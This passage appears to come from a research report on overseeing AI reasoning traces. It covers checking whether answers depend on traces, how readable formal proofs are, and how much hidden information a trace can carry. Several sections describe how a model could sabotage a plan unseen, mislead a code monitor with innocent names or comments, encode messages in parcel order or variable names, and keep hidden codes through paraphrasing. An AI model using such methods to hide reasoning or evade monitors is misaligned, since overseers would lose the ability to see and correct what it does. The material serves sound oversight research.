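An early answer doesn't prove that the rest of the trace was useless. The model may have been checking its answer and would have changed it if it had found a mistake. On a multiple-choice question, a first guess can also be right by luck. But if a model gives the same answer with no reasoning, an overseer can't assume that the trace produced it. The models in this study had at most about 30 billion parameters. Since GPT-6 Astra can solve much harder mathematics problems without written working, frontier models can presumably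 answer a much wider range of questions without a trace.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) reports another early signal. In five small models, a simple classifier could use the model's uncertainty over the first 300 tokens to predict fairly well whether the model would answer a school mathematics problem correctly. This may only reflect which problems are hard, so it is weaker evidence that the answer is already determined by that point.

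### Changing the trace to see whether the answer follows

Interrupting the trace is one way to test whether the answer depends on it. Datta and colleagues adapted this method from Lanham and colleagues. In the typed trace for the van, a tester could stop after step 9, where the van reaches B, and ask how much fuel will be left at the end. If the model replies "1 litre", it didn't need to write the remaining steps.

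Another test is to change a step and let the model continue. Step 7 of the typed trace adds up the fuel for the roads and gets 12 litres. If the tester changes this to 8, which is less than a full tank, the model should conclude in step 8 that buying fuel is unnecessary. If it still writes `must_buy: yes_no = yes`, it didn't get that conclusion from the number in step 7.

The tester has to choose the change carefully. Lowering the fuel level at B from 5 litres to 4 would leave the van with 0 litres at the end instead of 1, but the plan would stay the same. A tester who looked only at the plan would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the change. If the trace is in a formal language, a program can recompute the later steps and the expected answer, so testers can run this test on thousands of traces. If the trace is in English, someone has to judge what follows from each altered sentence.

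A model may also notice the altered number and correct it, which is good reasoning. If it writes the correction into the trace, the overseer can see what happened. If it gives the original answer without noting a correction, either it recomputed the total without writing it down or it had already decided on the answer, and this test doesn't distinguish between them.

These tests measure how much a model depends on its traces on average. They can't show that a particular trace was faithful, because the tester has to replace or interrupt that trace. Altered traces also differ from what the model would normally write, so the model may treat them differently from its own.

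### Letting only the program give the answer

The third option is to take the final answer away from the model, as in program-of-thought:

answer = output of the program

The answer now depends on the trace, because running the program produces it. If someone changes the last road from 5 litres to 4 in the Python program, the output changes accordingly, whatever answer the model would have given. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) reports that when reasoning models had to write in a fixed format and a program checked their traces, some final answers contradicted the trace before them. Taking the answer from the program's output prevents this. If the model writes a reply after the program has run, the final answer is no longer guaranteed to follow from the trace, because the reply could contradict the output.

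But the guarantee covers only the last link in a longer chain:

question → the model's computation, written or not → program → answer

That last link holds even for the hard-coded `print(5, 9, 6, 1)`. An overseer can catch such a program by requiring it to take the fuel figures as inputs and rerunning it with different figures, because the hard-coded program will still print the same four numbers.

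A program that passes this test does calculate the levels, but the model decided to buy fuel at B, possibly through reasoning it never wrote down. A solver would work out where to buy fuel, but the model would still decide which conditions to include and what numbers to put in them. If the model writes 2 litres for the road home, the program won't show whether it made a mistake or deliberately chose a number that would make the van run out of fuel.

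## Whether people can read and check the trace

A checker won't detect that the model wrote 2 litres for the road home instead of 5, so a person or another model has to read the trace. How readable the trace must be depends on what the reader needs to know. A trace can pass a machine check even if no person can follow it, and someone who follows every step may still not understand why the conclusion holds.

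Lean accepts the theorem that the van must buy 3 or 4 litres at B, and most of the proof is the word `omega`. A reader could make Lean print the term that `omega` built and check it line by line, but that would explain very little. The explanation fits in one sentence: the van reaches B with 5 litres and needs 8 to get home, so it is 3 short, and the tank has room for 4 more. Someone who understands this can also see that the van would have to fill the tank if the road home took 6 litres.

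### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function have real part ½. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no explanatory paper.

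Machine checking was quick. The next day, the communities around Lean and Mathlib certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and it had passed all four of Buzzard's tests for AI-written Lean. One of the checkers was con-leche, which comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. Its creator, Breitner, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in ordinary checkers. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to.

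People did have to read the statement of the theorem, which was easy in this case. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 contain the proof. Mathlib also had its own definition of the hypothesis, which experts had checked. Few problems have statements this easy to check. Buzzard's post on the Xena blog mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

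Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people had "digested" them. A result about the Euler equations of fluid flow came first because it had a human-readable proof. The paper on the related Navier–Stokes equations came second because its strategy was clear but it still needed a proper write-up. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last. Tao expected digestion to take some time, though mathematicians could at least ask a human author questions.

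Alpöge published a few pages of prose about the main ideas, but according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, experts couldn't make sense of them. One wrote, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." So English isn't automatically readable. A full prose version wouldn't have been readable either, since it would have run to 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

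Other people started writing guides within days. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the argument into fourteen components and summarises it in three steps:

1. Arithmetic gives an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers.
2. Analysis uses the bound to rule out zeros with a real part above ½.
3. A symmetry of the function rules out the nontrivial zeros below ½ as well.

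Lean has checked separately that the conclusion follows if the bound holds, so a reader can tell that the difficulty lies in the first step. The reader understands the proof's outline, but not why the bound holds.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a more detailed guide. Rubinstein wrote it with three AI models, and it had 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but doesn't prove any of them outright.

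On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length, so most of what made the original unreadable was unnecessary. They also made an edition for readers, which has 300,000 lines, about four times as many. Asking a model for the shortest proof that passes will therefore probably not produce the one that is easiest to follow.

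### Whether acceptance is enough

Mathematicians mostly agree that the Riemann Hypothesis is now settled, or soon will be, but disagree about what a proof is for. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the first reactions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check there is, but thought extracting its ideas would take years. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who compiled the code independently, told Scientific American that it was "an historic moment". James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, also leaned towards believing the proof but said that understanding it would take time (刘, 2026, *黎曼猜想证明获认证*).

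Torres recounts that on the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, people using AI models had reported problems in it. This gives some support to the case for relying on machines. Readers could at least follow Masullo's argument well enough to find fault with it, but months of expert reading had not established that it was sound.

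Taylor, who uses Lean for research, found that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that the Lean versions of his own papers were right. He already knew what those papers were supposed to say, though, an advantage that readers of an unfamiliar AI-written proof lack. When he just wants to check a theorem quickly, he lets AI translate the paper. But he thinks careful formalization led by a person gives perhaps the deepest understanding of all, because the person has to work out the best way to state and prove everything. Much of Lean's benefit to understanding therefore seems to go to the person who writes the proof.

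De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have a special status because readers can check them personally instead of taking someone's word. This requires that the proof be intelligible and that experts can share and discuss its ideas. A week before the Riemann proof, Benjamin Friedman made a similar point in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but regards doing so as basically an appeal to authority. Lean's defenders can reply that anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the check, but this only repeats the verdict and doesn't give a person a reason they could explain to a colleague.

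In *This is normal bad work*, a complaint about OpenAI's October papers, Huiberts (2026) says that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Lean doesn't distinguish between the two when it checks a proof. Mathematicians can sometimes work this out afterwards, as they did for an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, described in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

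The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hasn't yet accepted the machine's result. According to 刘, it still lists the problem as unsolved because its rules require formal publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians.

An overseer who only wants to know whether a theorem is true doesn't need an explanation if there is a checked proof and a readable statement of the theorem. But most overseers of AI agents also want to predict what the agent will do next or correct its approach, and a verdict of "accepted" helps little with either. They also rarely have a statement as good as Mathlib's, which people wrote and checked before any model attempted the proof.

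### Experiments with readers

The people who checked the Riemann statement were experts with two short files to read. A broader range of readers have done badly in experiments. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, on signal temporal logic. This language adds numbers and time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". The van's owner could use it to require at least 2 litres in the tank at every moment of the first hour.

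The participants saw rules for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid and had to decide whether the rules would keep the agent safe and let it finish its task. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. They tended to approve the rules, which made them more accurate on rules that worked and less accurate on rules that didn't. They were about as confident when wrong as when right, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. These tendencies are a problem for oversight, where the reader's main job is to catch faulty rules.

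*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether active learning, in which people practise on problems instead of just reading instructions, improves accuracy. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between people who practised, people who practised with feedback, and people who did neither, so the higher score can't be credited to the practice.

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied the mistakes that learners and researchers make with linear temporal logic, which can express the requirement that the van visit B before C. The study ran for two years and included three written surveys and one round in which participants thought aloud. People made mistakes both when reading formulas and when writing them, but more often when writing.

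Some misreadings come from English. The formula `loaded U at_c` requires the van to stay loaded until it reaches C, and to reach C at some point. Readers who take `U` as the everyday "until" may think that a van that circles forever with its parcels without reaching C satisfies it. Others read an "always" into a formula that has none. On its own, `fuel >= 2` applies only to the first moment, when the tank is full, so a rule that looks like a safety limit may restrict nothing.

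These experiments tested rules rather than reasoning traces, and temporal logic is probably harder to read than a short Python program or a typed trace about fuel, so the scores don't apply to every formal language. But people reading other formal languages could well have the same habit of approving what they read. A team that relies on human readers can measure this habit by inserting known faults into some traces and counting how many the readers catch.

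Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, did study traces. They trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions using one of four kinds:

- the original traces of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1
- summaries of those traces
- explanations written after the fact
- traces that an algorithm generated and that were verifiably correct

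In the same study, 100 people rated how interpretable each kind of trace was. Training on the R1 traces produced the most accurate models, but people rated those traces the least interpretable. A developer who trains for accuracy alone may therefore end up with traces that people find hard to read, even when they are in English. However, the ratings measure how readable people found a trace, not whether they could find a mistake in it. An explanation written after the fact can be easy to read without describing the original reasoning.

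### Making formal text easier to read

One remedy is a declarative proof style, in which the author states what is true at each stage instead of only giving commands. The proof assistant Isabelle has a language for this, Isar, and Lean allows it too:

```lean
theorem at_least_three (b : Int)
    (home : 0 ≤ 5 + b - 3 - 5) : 3 ≤ b := by
  have rest_of_trip : (3 : Int) + 5 = 8 := by omega
  have enough : 8 ≤ 5 + b := by omega
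  show 3 ≤ b
  omega
```

Each `have` line states an intermediate result, so a reader can follow the argument without running Lean: the rest of the trip takes 8 litres, the van must leave B with at least that much, and so it must buy at least 3. But Lean checks only whether these results are true, not whether the proof needs them. It would still accept the proof if someone deleted `rest_of_trip` or added ten true but irrelevant lines. A model could bury the important step among such lines, on purpose or not.

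The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a similar structure for ordinary mathematics in *How to Write a Proof* (1995). Each step has a number and its own proof, which can have numbered steps as well:

```
1. If the van buys b litres, it leaves B with 5 + b.
   1.1  It reaches B with 5.      Proof: 9 - 4 = 5.
   1.2  Buying adds b to the tank.
2. The rest of the trip takes 8.  Proof: 3 + 5 = 8.
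3. So b is at least 3.            Proof: by 1 and 2, 5 + b >= 8.
```

In a structured proof, a reader who accepts step 1 can skip the steps under it, and one who doubts it can read the next level down. Writing out the steps also exposes mistakes. Lamport recalls expanding a half-page textbook proof for students and discovering, five pages in, that it was wrong. But if the proof is in prose, a person still has to read the reasons to check them. Lamport's specification language TLA+ has a version of structured proofs that a program can check, but it brings back formal notation at the lowest level. Structured proofs are also longer, and a model could still put a false reason deep in the hierarchy, where few people will look.

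Controlled English avoids unfamiliar notation. It is a subset of English with fixed grammar rules, so a program can translate every permitted sentence into logic in exactly one way. Attempto Controlled English, developed at the University of Zurich, is a well-known example. Its weakness is that people read it as ordinary English and can misunderstand a sentence without noticing, whereas readers of Lean know when they don't understand something. For example, most people would take "The driver unloads a parcel with a label" to mean that the label is on the parcel, but Attempto's rules attach "with a label" to the verb, as if the driver used the label to do the unloading.

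The last option is to leave the trace in a formal language and have a model translate it into prose. This is the least work for the reader, but the model may hide a mistake in translation, as it can with a single formula. With a long proof, it also chooses what to leave out. Rubinstein's guide makes these choices clear by listing the inputs it takes from the Lean code and the parts that still need writing up. A less carefully written guide could be easier to read but describe an argument that isn't in the code. Bastounis and colleagues found such a mismatch between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Torres points out that the Riemann proof avoided this problem because it had no written version, so any new guide could introduce a mismatch.

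Links between the prose and the code make a translation easier to check. The illustrated guide to the Riemann proof, for example, links each step to its Lean source. Blueprints also help. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project on the prime number theorem in which software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend could pick one statement from the blueprint and prove it. They could check and even write a step without necessarily knowing how the whole proof worked. A blueprint therefore helps people divide up the reading, but somebody still has to understand why the pieces fit together.

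### Language models as readers

A language model can read 300,000 lines of Lean, which would exhaust a person, so a developer might use one as a monitor. For oversight, the monitor would need to detect bad intent in code or logic as well as it does in English, and there seems to be no direct evidence on whether it would. The monitoring tests by OpenAI and AISI don't show what happens when the reasoning is still visible but in a language other than English.

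The closest evidence concerns mistakes, not deliberate deception. In Hu and colleagues' `cache_remove` example, one misleading comment fooled both the model reviewing the code and the model judging its explanation. Monitors that read code could presumably be misled the same way. A model could try to mislead a monitor by giving variables innocent names or adding a reassuring comment, neither of which would change how the code runs. Deleting the comments and replacing the names before the monitor reads the code would prevent this, but it might also make the code harder for the monitor to understand, because models also rely on meaningful names.

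Intent is harder to check because formal languages have few words for motives. In English, a model sabotaging the plan so that the van runs out of fuel might write, "If I put 2 litres for the last road, the plan will pass and the van won't get back." In PDDL it would write only `(= (needs c a) 2)`, which doesn't show why it chose 2.

This could also make a system look safer than it is. If a monitor mainly reacts to remarks such as "Let's hack", it will raise fewer alarms after a switch to a formal language, even if the model behaves no better. To check for this, a developer could have a model carry out the same known sabotage in English and the formal language, mix in honest mistakes and ordinary traces, and compare how many sabotaged traces the monitor catches in each language at the same false-alarm rate.

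A field such as `reason: text` would give the model somewhere to state its motives. But if a developer rewards the model for giving acceptable reasons, it will learn to write them whether or not they are its real ones. An ungraded field is more promising, though the monitor would again depend on English for the part of the trace most relevant to judging intent.

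## Estimating how much hidden information a trace can carry

The van can unload its three parcels in any order, so a model could use the order to send a message, and an overseer could check every line of the plan and still miss it. Hidden information is content that a trace carries to a later reader, or to the model itself, without the overseer seeing it. Such information is hard to find without knowing the code, but it is often easier to work out the trace's capacity, which is the most it could reliably carry.

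### Two possible readers

The later reader might be another system, such as a second agent that receives the plan or another copy of the same model. In that case, the model hides a message that it already has. The reader might also be the model itself, which would then be using the trace as working memory for reasoning that the overseer can't follow. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, found that models have much more trouble learning to hide reasoning than learning to hide messages. (A trace that merely leaves out the real reasoning is unfaithful, but it doesn't hide anything in this sense.)

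The traditional way to look for a hidden message is to compare a text with innocent texts of the same kind. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that this doesn't work for reasoning traces, because nobody has a collection of traces known to be innocent. They compare two readers instead. The receiver may know the code. The sentinel is about as capable but doesn't know it. Both attempt the same task, with and without the trace:

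steganographic gap = receiver's gain from the trace − sentinel's gain from the trace

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel each solve 40% of a set of tasks without the trace. With it, the receiver solves 70% and the sentinel 50%. The receiver gains 30 points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 20 points, and the sentinel misses two thirds of the receiver's gain. The result depends on the choice of sentinel, since a weaker one would gain less even from an honest trace. It also depends on the task, and a gap of zero on one task doesn't rule out a hidden message about something else.

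The gap measures the information a reader uses, while capacity is a limit that an overseer can calculate in advance, whether or not the model hides anything.

### Counting the acceptable traces

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Two bits can distinguish four messages, three bits can distinguish eight, and *k* bits can distinguish 2^*k*. If a model can choose among *M* traces that the overseer would accept equally, and the reader knows what each one stands for, the choice can convey one of *M* messages. Setting 2^*k* equal to *M* gives

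capacity = log₂ *M* bits

This estimate assumes the reader receives the trace exactly as the model wrote it. If somebody paraphrases it first, the reader can distinguish fewer versions.

The van's three parcels can be unloaded in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. The fuel and the one-way roads fix everything else, so there are six valid plans, and one plan can carry log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. That is less than the 3.3 bits needed to encode a whole-litre fuel level from 0 to 9. But ten plans have 6¹⁰ combinations, or about 60 million, and can carry 25.8 bits. Capacity also grows quickly with the number of parcels, and a single plan with ten parcels can carry 21.8 bits.

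A Python program gives the model more choices. If a variable could plausibly have any of 8 names, the choice adds 3 bits. The program for the van has nine variables, so their names could carry 27 bits, more than the order of the parcels in ten plans. Comments, strings and free-text fields allow as much freedom as prose. In the typed trace, the model could have worded "one tank is not enough" in dozens of ways, and 64 acceptable wordings would add 6 bits. A comment can carry an unlimited amount of information if the format doesn't limit its length.

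A text of *n* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* tokens can carry at most *n* log₂ *V* bits, as *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) notes. For a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is 16.6 bits per token. This limit is very loose because nearly all of the sequences it counts are gibberish.

Limiting what reaches the reader gives a tighter bound on hidden information. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) considers software that checks each of an agent's requests against a list of *D* permitted kinds of action. If the software passes on only the kind of action and removes the rest of the request, each request can carry at most log₂(*D* + 1) bits, where the extra 1 stands for a blocked request. The van has three kinds of action, so the limit is 2 bits. In practice, a request also names a town or a parcel, and those choices add to the total.

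### How much a checker leaves open

The van problem has unusually few valid plans. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that counts the valid plans for a task without listing them, and reports results on tasks from planning competitions. With plans limited to the length of the best known solution, the median task had more than 100 valid plans, which is over 6.6 bits. When plans could be 50% longer, the median was above a million (about 20 bits) and the largest count was above 10²¹ (about 70 bits). These figures cover only the tasks for which a solver finished counting, and the others probably have more plans. Much of this freedom comes from allowing unnecessary actions, so an overseer can remove a good part of it by accepting only the shortest plans.

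Lean also leaves the writer many choices, since it accepts both long and short proofs of the same theorem. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) shortened AI-written proofs by an average of 87%, 57% and 49% on three sets of problems, and *Lean Refactor* (2026) shortened proofs of competition problems by an average of 70% to 88%.

Some of the extra length comes from unnecessary steps. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examined 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that 40% of the proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. If a proof could include or omit ten such claims in any combination, it would have 1,024 acceptable versions, and the choice among them could encode 10 bits. There is no sign that OpenAI's models hid anything this way. The simpler explanation is that nobody had trained them to be concise, but a checker that only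 tests validity would not distinguish hidden information from ordinary wordiness.

### Likely and unlikely choices

Counting treats all acceptable traces alike, but a model has habits. Suppose it unloads the parcels in numerical order 90% of the time and uses each of the other five orders 2% of the time. If all six orders suddenly became equally common, an overseer who kept records would notice. Entropy takes such habits into account:

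H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each option, and the sum runs over all options. When all six orders are equally likely, the entropy is 2.58 bits, the same as log₂ *M*. With the probabilities with which the model usually picks each order, it is 0.70 bits. So log₂ *M* is the limit for a model that only has to satisfy the checker, while entropy is the better guide if the model also has to avoid looking unusual.

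Nobody can list all the acceptable versions of an ordinary text, so researchers estimate entropy from how hard it is to predict what comes next. Claude Shannon did this by having people guess the next letter. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used language models instead. English kept getting more predictable as the models were given more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. Poetry was also harder to predict than Wikipedia, so English has no single entropy figure.

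Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, measured how well 80 models could compress text published in July 2026, which amounts to measuring how well they could predict it. The compression rates for Gemma-4-31B, the best model in their main comparison, convert to these figures:

| Type of text | Bits per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|
| English fiction | 730 |
| Markdown documents | 630 |
| News | 600 |
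| Mathematics papers | 480 |
| Python | 330 |
| C++ | 250 |

Python has a little over half as much entropy per character as news. Markdown adds headings and lists to what is mostly prose, and it is no more predictable than news. This suggests that a semi-formal trace with long text fields would have about as much room for hidden information per character as English.

These numbers overestimate hidden information because they include the content. A news story is hard to predict partly because the reader doesn't know the news, whereas a reader who has seen the van question already knows most of what the trace will contain. Model-written text is also more predictable than most human writing. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) found 14% to 20% less entropy per word in the output of several models than in a collection of American English writing.

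Most of the entropy in code seems to be in its names. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, removed the comments from 285,249 Python functions and measured the entropy of the rest. It was about 5.1 bits per token for human-written code and 5.3 for ChatGPT's. When they replaced every name and literal value (such as a number or string) with a label for its type, the figures fell to about 0.95 and 0.82. They used simple statistical predictors, so the figures would be lower with a language model. The replacement also removes some content, because the labels don't show which variable a line uses. Even so, a team that wants to reduce the capacity of its Python traces should probably start with the variable names.

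A formal language isn't automatically predictable to a model. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) had two models write the same seven operations in six languages for programming graphics chips and other hardware. The models' entropy per token was 1.6 to 1.7 times as high in TVM IR, a compiler's internal language, as in the much more common CUDA, probably because they had seen less TVM IR. A newly invented typed format for reasoning traces may have the same problem, at least until the model has had enough training in it.

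### Evidence from watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output so that a program can later recognise the text as machine-written. Watermarks and hidden messages both require text that could acceptably continue in several ways. Research on watermarking therefore gives some idea of how much of this freedom different kinds of text have.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) uses the sentence about the quick brown fox and a standard line of code that sums a list of numbers to show why predictable text is hard to watermark. After the first few tokens, the rest is almost fixed, so people and models write the same thing, and changing a token makes the text worse. In a test on 500 passages, the detector recognised 98.4% of those with a watermark, and all the misses were among the most predictable (lowest-entropy)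 quarter.

Code was much harder to watermark. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, applied the same method to programs written by the model StarCoder. Without a watermark, StarCoder solved 33.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. A weak watermark lowered the success rate to 29.6%, and the detector recognised only 40.2% of the programs. A stronger watermark raised detection to 65.2% but lowered the success rate to 25.3%. On a set of data-science problems, a strong watermark cut the success rate from 26.3% to 8.6%.

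This fits the idea that code leaves less room than prose, but part of the difficulty is that the programs are short. The human-written solutions to these problems averaged only 57 tokens, which makes a statistical pattern hard to detect. Lee, Hong and colleagues also got much better results when they put the watermark only where the model was uncertain, rather than on predictable tokens. StarCoder then solved 32.6% of the HumanEval problems, and the detector recognised 83.5% of the programs. Code therefore does have room for a signal, mostly in a small number of places.

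### Freedom that token counts miss

Measuring the entropy at each token of one finished text can give too low a figure, because it leaves out the texts the model could have written instead. Suppose a model starts its trace in the usual way 90% of the time, after which only one continuation makes sense. The other 10% of the time, it sets the problem up differently and has 1,000 equally good continuations. In a typical trace, the entropy is 0.47 bits at the first choice and zero afterwards. Including the continuations of the rarer opening raises the entropy to 1.47 bits, and counting all 1,001 acceptable traces gives a capacity of almost 10 bits.

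*Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026) demonstrated that this matters in practice. It compared watermarks that work token by token with one that treats a whole sentence as a single choice, on tasks where the content is largely fixed. On a scale where 100 means no misses and no false alarms, the sentence-level watermark improved detection from 45.7 to 77.1 for translations and from 44.9 to 89.7 for summaries, with little change in text quality. The paper also reports an improvement for code. A low entropy per token, such as CUDA's, is therefore weak evidence that a trace has little capacity.

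Reasoning traces may also have more room for hidden information than other outputs. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) tested what happens when single tokens are missing, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. In every combination, tokens in the final answer were critical to its correctness much more often than tokens in the chain of thought. A model could presumably change many words in its trace and still reach the same answer.

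These watermarking experiments are only a rough guide to capacity. A watermark usually conveys only that a machine wrote the text, and it has to do so without making the text worse. The experiments indicate where there is room for a signal, but not how many bits a model trying to hide information could encode.

### Why length matters

The total depends on how long the trace is:

total entropy = number of characters × average entropy per character

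At the rates for Gemma-4-31B, a Python trace has as much entropy as news-style prose once it is 1.8 times as long. The traces for the van come out on both sides of that line. If the typed steps are about as predictable as Python, the totals are roughly:

| Trace | Characters | Rate used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 270 | News | 160 bits |
| Python | 210 | Python | 70 bits |
| Typed steps | 700 | Python | 230 bits |

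The Python program is both shorter and more predictable than the English. The typed trace has a lower rate, but it is so much longer that its total is higher. Its real total is probably lower than this estimate because it quotes the question and repeats names, but the example shows why comparing traces per token or per character can mislead.

Formal traces can be shorter than free-form ones. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) gives typical lengths of 200 to 700 tokens for structured reasoning about a programming task and 2,000 to 7,000 for free-form reasoning. Length also varies a lot within one language, as the shortened Lean proofs show.

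When a model reasons in English and then translates the result into a formal language, the choices it makes in translation add to the hidden information the English can already carry. Discarding the English before any later reader sees it can stop a message to another system, but it can't prevent hidden reasoning, because the model has already used the English while working.

### What the estimate is good for

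No published experiment seems to compare the hidden capacity of prose, code, proofs and plans using the same problems and model. The claim that formal traces can carry less hidden information therefore rests on indirect evidence from compression and watermarking. That evidence is fairly good for common programming languages if comments are removed. It is much weaker for Lean and PDDL, where padded proofs and the number of valid plans suggest that a trace can pass a checker and still have plenty of room for hidden information.

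An overseer can still make a useful estimate for a particular system by listing the choices that the checker ignores. For the van, these are the order of the parcels, any names the model invents, and any free text. If the choices are independent, the overseer can add up their bits. Free text usually accounts for most of the total, so it is worth counting separately.

The estimate should cover everything the same reader will see, not just one trace. If an agent writes 10,000 plans like the van's, and the parcel order is the only choice in each, together they can carry about 25,800 bits. This is a little over 3 kilobytes, or about a page of plain text. Even a single plan with a small capacity can be unsafe, because a yes-or-no signal such as "start now" needs only one bit.

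## Removing the room for hidden information

An overseer can reduce a trace's capacity for hidden information by having it rewritten before anyone else reads it. A second language model can paraphrase a prose trace, which should scramble any code that depends on the original wording, though the new wording is still chosen by a model. If the trace is formal, a program can convert it to a canonical form, the single agreed way of writing all traces that mean the same thing, so that no choice of wording remains.

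### Paraphrasing in 2023

Roger and Greenblatt (2023) ran the first careful test of paraphrasing as a way to remove hidden reasoning, in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They began by showing that hidden reasoning could help a model. They trained GPT-3.5 to agree with users' political views, which it could work out only by identifying a US presidential election from hints. They taught it to encode the election year by choosing one of 18 bland opening sentences, such as "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand." The model then matched the user's views 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. Opening sentences chosen at random didn't help.

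They then measured how much hidden information survives a paraphrase:

1. A program that can call a language model answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
2. A weaker model paraphrases the answer, in some tests keeping only what is relevant to the question.
3. A decoder that knows the code tries to recover the bits.
4. Another model judges the answers before and after, since a defence that ruins them is no use.

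If the hidden string has *n* bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly in a share *f* of cases, the estimated capacity is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

For example, if a 30-bit string survives 5% of the time, the capacity is about 1.2 bits per answer. This is an underestimate, because the formula treats a partly recovered string as completely lost.

Roger and Greenblatt tried several ways of hiding information, including watermarks, invented acronyms and codes the model devised itself. Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte. At that rate, a 20-kilobyte reasoning trace could still carry about 60 bits. The paraphrases were nearly as good as the originals on mathematics questions but measurably worse on open-ended ones.

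The result depends on the paraphraser being weaker than the writer, because a paraphraser that can read the hidden message might preserve it. But a weak paraphraser may not understand the text well enough to change it safely. In code, it may not know whether it can swap two function calls. It may be unable to replace an example the writer chose for a hidden reason. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising writers for unusual choices, such as any example other than the standard one, which is a step towards a canonical form.

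### Doubts in 2026

Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing on summaries of loan applications. They trained a model to hide the applicant's nationality in each summary and to decide from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. In the data, English applicants always got the loan and Welsh applicants never did. Before paraphrasing, the model made the right decision every time with each of six codes. These are its scores afterwards, where 50% is what guessing would give:

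| What carried the nationality | After a mild paraphrase | After a strong paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or in lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| The word "employment" or the word "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| A neutral summary, or a sceptical one that complains of missing information | 100% | 95% |
| A favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

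The mild paraphraser, whose instructions came from an earlier Anthropic test for hidden reasoning, fully removed only one of the six codes. The strong paraphraser, which was told to disrupt every possible code, did much better against codes that used formatting and word choice. But it damaged the content of 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the code. In one case, it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses.

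Neither paraphraser was very effective against the last two codes, because they put the signal in the meaning, and a paraphraser that preserves the meaning also preserves the signal.

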